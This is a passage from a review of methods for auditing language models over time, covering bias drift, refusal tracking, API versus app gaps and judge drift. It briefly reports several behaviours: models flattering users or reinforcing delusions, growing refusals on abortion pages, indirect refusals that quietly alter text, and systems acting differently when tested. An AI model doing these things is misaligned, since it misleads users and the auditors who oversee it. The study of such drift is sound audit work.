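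The fall in the elite premium from 0.47 to 0.37 is statistically significant if every call counts as a separate observation. But each run had 5,400 calls and only 36 founder names, so each name appeared 150 times. A model may react in its own way to a particular name, so 150 calls with one name provide little evidence about other names. When Facchini treated the name as the unit, the fall was no longer significant, and neither was any other single change after correction for multiple tests. A joint test of all nine biases was still significant (p = 0.005), so the overall pattern had changed, but the evidence that the elite premium itself shrank is weaker.

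The cause is unknown. The prompts from the two years are identical byte for byte, so they cannot explain the difference. But in 2025 Facchini did not record which model the provider reported using, and OpenAI's billing history no longer went back that far. OpenAI may have served the same model differently (version drift) or put another model behind the name (product drift), and an auditor cannot tell which from the outputs.

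Only one of the four original models was available for this test, so the result is weak evidence of how often dated snapshots change. Other models also varied considerably over short periods. For OpenAI's newer gpt-5.6-sol, the premium was 0.34 in September and 0.17 in October. Within the September run alone, it rose from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second, a larger change than gpt-4.1's over a year. The premium for Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, which was significant even by the stricter test. Facchini retested each model only once after five weeks, which is too few runs to estimate how much the models normally vary.

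*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) criticises several earlier studies for not stating the smallest change they could detect. One is an audit by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same undated alias and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Facchini does report that, for the elite premium in gpt-4.1, the test could reliably detect a change in d of about 0.10, counting each call separately. The measured fall was 0.10, at the edge of what the audit could detect.

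### The same bias in newer models

Repeated audits found a premium for elite education much more consistently than they agreed on its size. The premium was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five providers. In October 2026, Facchini tried six different pitches on six models, and the premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions involved gpt-5.6-sol.

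An auditor could easily have misread how the bias changed between models. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders at a rate 7 percentage points higher than other founders, and in its 2026 successor the gap was 33 points. Among funded founders, however, the elite advantage in the amount received shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at these amounts would have concluded that the bias had fallen by about two thirds.

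Cohen's d can rise even when the gap in euros shrinks, so readers need both numbers. Between Mistral's older and newer models, the gap fell from €24,084 to €19,691, but d rose from 0.23 to 0.51 because the newer model's amounts varied less, with a standard deviation of €39,000 compared with €106,000.

Facchini also tested these successors a year after the models they replaced. Facchini tested the old and new models on the same day only for OpenAI, which separates the effect of a new model from the effect of time. The overall pattern of bias differed between those two models, but the difference in the elite premium was not significant after correction.

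### How much notice providers give

By autumn 2026, Google and Mistral had retired the models Facchini had audited a year earlier. DeepSeek's model was no longer available through the pay-per-call plan Facchini had used, from the hosting company Together AI. OpenAI still served gpt-4.1 but had announced that it would shut the model down on 14 January 2027.

Facchini also examined what the five providers and Together AI promise in their documentation and contracts. The table compares the stated minimum notice for standard models with what happened to the models in the audit.

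| Company | Stated minimum notice | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for gpt-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Had not retired its audited model |
| Google | None | About 3.5 months for gemini-2.0-flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Published only the removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company did not say whether either applied. Customers could have done little to enforce the notice periods, because they are in documentation that the companies can edit. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same.

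Six months would also be too short for some legal purposes. New York City requires employers to get an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools and accepts the result for up to a year, so an employer's audit could still be valid after the audited model no longer exists.

These notice periods cover retirements and replacements. Changes to how a company serves an existing model are harder to date. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. Anthropic promises that its dated models will stay fixed, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. Anthropic did give a date for one such change, 1 July 2026, when it brought back Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and the same underlying model. Facchini found no document recording a change that would explain the results for gpt-4.1.

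### Daily questions during an election

More frequent tests can narrow down when a change happened. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, questioned 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024, during the US presidential campaign. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for instance by adding "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". With 32 unrelated questions from standard tests, this made more than 12,600 prompts. They collected over 16 million responses, according to Fortune (2025).

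The researchers divided the election questions into two groups. The first had 158 questions whose answers should not have depended on the news, such as how the election process works. The other 415 were about things that could change during the campaign, such as who would win a state. Eight of the models had no internet access, so the campaign could not directly change their answers.

To compare thousands of free-text answers, the team used software that turns each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. It then measured how far each day's answer (u) was from the average answer to the same question over the whole study (v):

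distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they have nothing in common. A lasting change in a model's answers usually appears as a step on a chart of this distance. But if a model switched from one fixed answer to another exactly halfway through the study, both answers would be equally far from the average and the chart would show no step. Comparing each day with the first week rather than with the average would avoid this.

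The clearest abrupt changes in the charts came on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The last has a known cause: OpenAI switched the name gpt-4o from its May snapshot to its August one that day. Only the charts for GPT-4o changed, so the method detected a real update and dated it correctly.

Cen and colleagues could not explain the step on 3 September, which affected several Claude and GPT models at once. Two rival companies are unlikely to have changed several models on the same day, and the team was requesting at least one of the Claude models by a dated name. The study also switched to a different Perplexity model that day. The researchers may have changed something else in their own software then, though the paper does not discuss this. Google's Gemini model showed no such step, but its noisier answers could have hidden one.

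Even the clear steps changed little of substance. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to predict the vote on the grounds that an accurate prediction was not possible. Afterwards, its refusals began with an apology and were worded slightly differently. A voter would hardly have noticed the change, but it was detectable because it occurred across many questions.

The answers also varied from day to day, although the team had set the temperature of the offline models to zero to minimise randomness. The paper reports no duplicate runs on the same day, so it is unclear how much of this variation was ordinary noise. To save money, the team cut off every response after 128 tokens, which made some answers look too stable. Some models with web search had only restated the question by then, so their responses resembled one another whatever the full answers would have been.

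The team spent $33,482, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. Most voters use chatbots, but the team tested models through their APIs because chatbots limited the number of questions and could adapt their answers to earlier chats unless the researchers opened new accounts every day.

### Refusals to repeat Wikipedia

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a system that tracks what language models refuse to say. The system prompts each model to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. The researchers fixed the version of each page so that later edits to Wikipedia cannot affect the results. Every two weeks, the system tests OpenAI's models in addition to DeepSeek's, which it tests in both English and Chinese, and publishes the refusal rates on a website.

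Refusals were rare overall, at 3.9% for GPT-4.1, 1.2% for GPT-5 and about 2.6% for DeepSeek. But DeepSeek refused 30.9% of the pages on topics politically sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% shortly afterwards. OpenAI did not announce these changes. Dai and colleagues noted that Texas was passing a law against distributing abortion medication at the time, but had no evidence that this influenced OpenAI.

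These percentages are based on at most ten pages per topic, so chance can change them a lot. GPT-5's rise to 20% on abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". If a model had a 40% chance of refusing each of ten pages in every run, its refusal rate would go from 20% or less in one run to 60% or more in the next about 3% of the time, with no change in the model. That is unlikely for any one topic, but AI Watchman follows hundreds, and the researchers looked into the most striking changes.

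They therefore repeated some of the prompts for GPT-4.1 another 100 times each.

| Wikipedia page | Why the team chose it | Explicit refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | The model regularly refused it | 100 |
| Abortion | The model had recently begun to refuse it | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | The model had not refused it before | 75 |
| Skilled worker | Unrelated page, as a control | 0 |

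In the repeated runs, GPT-4.1 was by then consistently refusing abortion pages, and the researchers concluded that its refusals had probably increased. The result for "Anti-abortion movements" supports this, since earlier runs should have recorded refusals if the model had already been refusing that page 75% of the time. But the team had not run the prompts 100 times before the apparent change, so it could not measure how much refusals had increased.

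The way the system identifies refusals also affects comparisons between models. It looks for phrases such as "I can't repeat", which the researchers collected from each model's first round of answers, so a model that later refused in new words could appear to have become more permissive. The count also misses indirect refusals, where a model seems to cooperate but changes the text or omits parts of it. The researchers say newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly do this, so GPT-5's low refusal rate may overstate how readily it repeats text.

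### Reports from ChatGPT users

API tests do not show how well a chatbot serves its users. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes a method closer to a user panel, in which people use a browser extension to submit a ChatGPT conversation along with what they wanted from it, how it went and a satisfaction score from 1 to 5. Participants choose which conversations to share and can delete them later, which avoids some of the privacy problems of recording everything.

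In a two-week pilot, 26 college students submitted 206 reports, 194 of which the researchers could analyse. The average satisfaction score was 4.19, yet students did not get what they wanted in 23.1% of the conversations, so a satisfaction score alone would have hidden many of these failures. Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with one. Length may not be the cause, since people probably ask more follow-up questions when a task is difficult or the first answer is poor.

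The pilot was too short to detect change over time. A longer one would have the same difficulty as other panels, because students ask about different things during exams than at the start of term. Ojewale and colleagues also asked participants for conversations they thought worth reflecting on, so the 23.1% does not estimate how often ChatGPT fails in general. The reports would be more useful for finding problems that auditors could then test with fixed prompts.

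### A daily test of Claude Code

The closest equivalent to a daily search index is MarginLab's tracker of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which combines a Claude model with software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, MarginLab has no connection to any AI company. The tracker runs a selection of programming tasks every day and checks whether the success rate has fallen significantly. It always uses the newest version of Claude Code and the best available model, so it measures what a customer gets that day. A drop could come from the model or from the software around it.

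The daily test has only 50 tasks. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports how far the success rate has to move before the tracker counts the change as significant:

| Period | Number of results | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 13.8 percentage points |
| One week | 350 | 4.8 points |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 points |

If a model became five points worse overnight, the decline would therefore probably go unnoticed for several days. The tracker would also produce false alarms, as search indices do. With a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would cause about 18 a year, about half of which would look like declines.

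Running more tasks would help but cost more. A co-creator of SWE-bench, an earlier coding test, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. MarginLab's operator said even 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day through the API and was using a $200-a-month subscription instead.

In January 2026, during a public discussion of the tracker, a member of the Claude Code team confirmed that Anthropic had introduced an error in the software around the model on 26 January and reversed it on 28 January. The statement confirmed that Claude Code had briefly got worse, but not that the error had caused the tracker's readings. The tracker ran 50 tasks a day, so two days of results would reveal only a large drop.

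A longer episode followed that spring, when users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate product changes, all of which it had fixed by 20 April, and said that the API had not been affected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change reached a different group of users at a different time, so people described very different symptoms. An auditor who sent prompts to the API every day could have found no problem and wrongly dismissed the complaints.

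Even a daily test of Claude Code itself could have missed one of the three faults. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Willison (2026), a change on 26 March was meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept clearing it at every later turn, which made it seem forgetful and repetitive. A benchmark that works through each task without such a break would not have triggered the bug.

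## Which audit methods carry over to language models, and which need changing?

Most platform audit methods work on language models, and several of the repeated model audits have already used them. The controls for noise need the least change. It is harder to test the product people use and to score free text the same way each year.

| Method | How well it transfers | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
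| Duplicate control | Well | One pair of accounts is too few |
| Simulated users | Well, for chatbots that remember earlier chats | The invented history consists of conversations, not clicks |
| Scraping | Technically well, but some providers' terms forbid it | The software has to recognise when an answer is complete |
| User panel | Well | Members can ask set questions from their own accounts |
| Paying for access | Well, for the API | The results may not apply to the app |
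| Daily index | Well, for models without web access | The index must allow for changes in the scoring |
| Distance between two lists | Only for cited sources | Free text needs a human or automated judge |

### Duplicate controls

The controls that Hannák and colleagues used on Google have close equivalents for chatbots. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. For each question, the researchers' software opened all the sessions, selected the models and entered the prompt, then waited until every session was ready before submitting all the prompts within seconds. The researchers also turned off memory and started a new chat for each question. Waiting between questions, as search auditors did, does not help with a chatbot that stores facts about its users.

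Wang, Baumann and colleagues also asked the same 200 questions about social bias from three similar accounts at each provider. The ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. An auditor with only the first and third accounts would have estimated the noise at 0.1 percentage points, and one with only the first and second would have estimated it at 3.2. The differences were not statistically significant, but they show how unreliable a single pair of accounts can be as a measure of noise.

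Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot the same 200 multiple-choice questions from three accounts. Accounts A and B are identical, but their answers differ on 24 questions, or 12%. Account C has a different history, and its answers differ from A's on 38 questions, or 19%. The noise floor is 12%, so the history might explain the other 7 percentage points, or 14 questions.

One run is not enough evidence for this result. The formula that Imana and colleagues used for job ads gives a Z of about 1.93, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The formula is only a rough guide here because both comparisons use the same questions and account A. Repeating the questions from the same three accounts would reduce the effect of randomness in the answers but could not rule out that the provider had put account C in a different A/B test.

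The auditor therefore needs several accounts with each history, assigned at random, and tests whether accounts with different histories disagree more than accounts with the same history. If history has no effect, the real grouping is no more likely than any other to show the largest excess disagreement between groups. With three accounts per history, there are only 10 ways to split the six accounts into two equal groups, so even the strongest possible result would occur by chance one time in 10. With four accounts per history, there are 35 ways and the chance is about 3%. With five, there are 126 ways and the chance is below 1%.

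Four accounts per history is therefore the minimum for the conventional 5% threshold. A second run on another day, with new accounts, would guard against a temporary fault at the provider. The excess would still show only that history changes the answers. To find out whether history makes them worse, the auditor would have to compare them with the correct answers.

### Simulated and real histories

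Feed auditors had to invent a viewing history for each simulated user, and chatbot auditors likewise have to invent past conversations. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, compared simulated histories with real accounts. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who pasted set prompts into their own chatbots and sent back the answers. The researchers also sent the prompts to the same models through the API, both with no history and with three kinds of simulated history: a randomly chosen conversation, a conversation relevant to the question, or a short description of the user.

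Real users got more varied answers than the API gave without a history. When asked to recommend companies, the API named Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% for real users' chatbots. Adding past conversations to the API prompt produced less variety than real users saw, while adding a description of the user tended to produce more. An auditor who chose the wrong kind of simulated history could therefore underestimate or overestimate personalisation, as the TikTok auditors could with a poor script. Wang, Ho and Koyejo suggest calibrating simulated users with data from real ones.

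The researchers did not compare real users with new, empty accounts in the same apps, so some of the extra variety may come from differences between the app and the API rather than from people's histories. Participants also dropped out when the survey was longer, so the researchers used only 13 prompts. Researchers can use such a panel to check whether simulated users are realistic, but they could hardly use it to run a test with thousands of prompts.

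### Scraping a chatbot

Scraping software for search engines needs only moderate changes to work on language models. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, adapted its search tools to Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot with web access. Its *Algorithmic Auditing of LLM-based search engines (AALLM)* (2024) describes how the group turned 119 question templates into 11,164 prompts by filling in names and topics and translating the results. The software sent the prompts through connections in different countries and stored the answers and their sources.

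Automated data collection can fail in some new ways with chatbots. An answer appears gradually, so software that saves the page too early gets only part of it. Wang, Baumann and colleagues checked each page twice a second and saved it only after two separate signs that the answer was complete. They also found that one app turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, which changed the test, so their software entered the text without pasting it.

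Scraping an app is also slow. The team limited itself to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the providers and setting off their bot defences. At that rate, asking 200 questions five times takes 20 hours.

### The API and the app

An auditor who pays for API access is a customer, like the researchers who bought ads on Facebook. But those researchers were measuring the ad delivery system itself, while an auditor using the API is testing a service that most chatbot users never use.

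Wang, Baumann and colleagues compared the API and app versions of seven systems on nine sets of test questions. Each system scored higher on average through the API, by 3.4 percentage points overall. The table shows how much the gap varied.

| Measure | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between repeated runs, all systems | 96.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, sentences with an ambiguous reference | 94.0% | 75.0% |
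| Claude Haiku 4.5, avoiding flattery in moral disputes | 72.6% | 44.2% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, questions about social bias | 91.5% | 93.9% |

For the flattery test, the researchers described each dispute twice, first with the writer in the right and then with the writer in the wrong. A system failed if it sided with the writer both times.

The choice between API and app could change which model looked better. On the social bias questions, GPT 5.4 Thinking did better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but worse in the app. An auditor who used the app one year and the API the next could easily mistake the difference between the two for a change in the model.

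The researchers tried to make the API behave like the app. They added publicly circulated copies of the apps' hidden instructions, which made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the app's but hardly reduced the gap in accuracy. Changing the temperature made no significant difference. They could not confirm that the app and the API used the same model, so a difference between models may explain part of the gap.

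The gap between API and app results can also reverse from one model to another. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to users with delusions or conspiracy theories. Another language model played the user in 20-turn conversations, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. The study had only 14 conversations for each model through each access route, but the contrast suggests that auditors cannot apply a fixed correction to API results.

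The gap between app and API is easy to overstate for chatbots that search the web. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*) sent 117 real users' requests for product recommendations to the ChatGPT and Gemini apps, and sent each request to the matching API a fraction of a second after the app answered. They repeated the procedure three times. The table gives the average overlap (Jaccard index) of the websites cited.

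| Comparison | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| App with API | 12.0% | 14.8% |
| App with itself, on repeated questions | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| API with itself, on repeated questions | 37.9% | 43.0% |

The overlap was 12%, but even repeating a question in the ChatGPT app produced only 26% overlap. The access route therefore explains roughly 14 points of the difference, and noise explains most of the rest. The repeated questions were typically about two hours apart, so some of that noise may reflect real changes on the web, and the effect of the access route may be slightly larger.

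Some features of the answers were steadier than the sources. ChatGPT stated a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini. When the researchers asked ChatGPT the same question three times, whether it stated a preference varied for only 21% of questions. Measures like this suit long-term monitoring better than lists of sources, because auditors can distinguish smaller changes from random variation.

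Testing only the API, which is cheaper, would be enough to detect change if the gap between the app and the API stayed constant. But Wang, Baumann and colleagues did not measure whether it does, and the faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 did not affect the API. A reasonable compromise is to test the API every day and ask a small sample of the same questions in the app every week or month. If the gap changes, the app needs a fuller test.

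Buying ads may become a way to audit chatbots. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026. Researchers could run pairs of job ads there, as they did on Facebook, if OpenAI gives advertisers enough information about who saw the ads.

### Finding the cause of a change

Without web access, no outside content can affect a model's answers, so a change larger than the usual random variation suggests that the provider or the auditor's own software caused it. When the model can search the web, the cause of a change is as hard to identify as it was for Google's rankings.

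A chatbot with web access may recommend a different phone than it did before because the provider updated the model, because its search tool ranked pages differently, or because a reviewer published a new article. Auditors can narrow this down by asking each question with and without web search. If only the answers with web search change, the model is a less likely cause.

A third version of the test can give the model the same web pages each time. The auditor saves a few pages, includes their text in the prompt and turns off web search. If the answers change, new content on the web cannot be the reason. AI Watchman uses fixed versions of Wikipedia pages for the same purpose.

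These tests depend on controls that providers do not always offer. Wang, Baumann and colleagues could not switch off web search in Gemini, so they had to begin each prompt by asking it not to search. Providers also differ in how much information they give about sources. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT's API listed an average of 37 search results for each question, and the answer cited about three of them. Gemini's API lists only the sources linked to the answer. An auditor who saves ChatGPT's full list can check whether the search results changed along with the answer.

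### Scoring free text over time

Search auditors could compare two lists of links with simple arithmetic. The same arithmetic works for multiple-choice answers and cited sources, but not for judging whether a paragraph is biased, flattering or dangerous. That takes a person or another language model, and either can become stricter or more lenient over time.

Human graders don't always agree. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, two research assistants graded every reply for eight kinds of behaviour. Their grades had a correlation of only 0.41, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Each assistant agreed more closely with GPT-5, which graded the same replies, than with the other assistant. AI Forensics recommends a written codebook and a second annotator to check every label, which improves quality but makes frequent audits expensive.

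An automated judge costs less, but its provider can update or retire it, as can happen with the model being tested. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals. When one judge was updated from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score as each other, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were replaced by others. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone who read only the comments might not have noticed the problem.

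Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change:

- If all the scores move up or down but the order stays the same, the auditor can adjust the new scores to match the old scale.
- If the order changes, no adjustment can fix it, and the auditor has to rescore the old answers with the new judge.
- If nearly everything gets the same score, the auditor should not use the new judge for that task.

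They estimate that about 200 test calls on known examples are enough to tell these cases apart before the new judge scores anything important. The examples have to come from the same subject area, because the Mistral judge that failed on research proposals could still tell good code reviews from bad ones.

Auditors also need to notice when a judge changes without warning. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes keeping a set of anchors, which are answers that people have already scored, and having the current judge rescore one of them at regular intervals. The answers and their human scores never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from the judge.

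Repeated checks of this gap produce false alarms, just as daily tests of Claude Code do. When Li ran an ordinary test after every new score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the sequences in which nothing had changed. Li instead multiplies the evidence together:

evidence = (1 + λ₁d₁) × (1 + λ₂d₂) × … × (1 + λₙdₙ)

Here d is the difference between the latest gap and the average gap at the start, and λ is a weight set before the new score arrives. The weights are small enough that no factor is negative. If the judge has not changed, the differences average out to zero, and the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the threshold of 20, however often the auditor checks. The calculation has one version for each direction, and if the judge becomes consistently more lenient or stricter, the evidence in the matching version tends to grow until it passes the threshold. The full method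 tracks several scores in both directions, so its threshold is higher.

In Li's main test, this method detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system under test. With a stricter scoring prompt, which also made the system look worse, it identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs. Errors can occur when the system's alarm goes off well before enough anchors have appeared to reveal the change in the judge.

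Auditors who can run a judge on their own machines can avoid updates by keeping the same one indefinitely, but its scores can still become less reliable. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge's scores can match people's less closely when the answers being scored change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on older models' answers performed poorly on answers from newer, stronger models. Auditors therefore need to add some recent answers to the anchors periodically, while keeping the old ones for comparison.

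The simplest protection is to keep every raw answer. Wang, Baumann and colleagues saved the complete page for each response and extracted the text later, so anyone with the files can apply a new scoring method to old answers. A useful archive would also include the exact prompt, the settings, the date, the model name the provider reported and the judge's version. At the prices Li reports for a strong judge, rescoring 100,000 short answers would cost about $156.

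Such an archive would help explain why GPT-5's behaviour reversed between August and October 2025. Harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones about ten to one in August, and the ratio was roughly the opposite in October. Kirgis and colleagues ran only the October test. They took the August results from SpiralBench, the earlier project that had supplied their prompts. A language model graded the conversations, and another played the user. The grading alone is unlikely to explain such a large change, and one judge could regrade both sets of conversations to check. Regrading could not show whether the simulated user had changed. Testing that would require replaying the same user messages.

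### Questions that providers can learn

Publishing an audit's questions lets other people repeat it, but the questions can then end up in a model's training data. The model may give better answers to those questions without improving at anything else. A provider could handle known test questions specially, for instance by sending them to a better model. Systems may also behave differently when they are being tested.

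Keeping the questions private helps only partly, because the provider receives every prompt the auditor sends. Auditors can write more questions than they need, divide them at random and hold some back. If scores later rise on the questions in regular use but not on the held-back ones, the model has probably learned the test. Each held-back set works only once, so auditors who monitor a model for years have to keep writing new ones.

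### Whether the comparison holds

A sceptic could object that platforms are a poor precedent for language models. The harm a feed does depends on who uses it and what other people post. The sceptic would argue that a model's behaviour is a property of the model, so engineers can test it like any other software, and methods for studying audiences and content are irrelevant.

This is largely true of a dated model that an auditor queries through the API with no history or web access. Such a model has no audience in the relevant sense, and the auditor can omit many of the controls that feeds require. But the auditor still has to separate noise from change and trust the provider about which model its name refers to. Both problems come from testing someone else's changing system from outside, as platform auditors also did.

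The objection is much weaker for chatbots. Wang, Ho and Koyejo found that answers collected from real people's accounts varied more than answers from the API, though the app itself may account for part of the difference. A user's own messages also shape the rest of a conversation. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often in the app, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation and GPT-5 mostly near the end, which a test with single questions would have missed. A chatbot that reads the web or shows ads also depends on outside content, as a search engine does.

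The sceptic is right that a model's behaviour is different from the harm it causes. The same flattering answer may amuse one person and reinforce another's delusion, and fixed prompts cannot measure how often each happens. Measuring that requires research on real users, such as a panel or an experiment like the one that reordered people's feeds on X.

A finding about TikTok can go out of date because people upload different videos, even if TikTok changes nothing. Findings about a language model without web access can't go out of date this way, so auditors can't judge how often to test such a model from how quickly TikTok findings went out of date.
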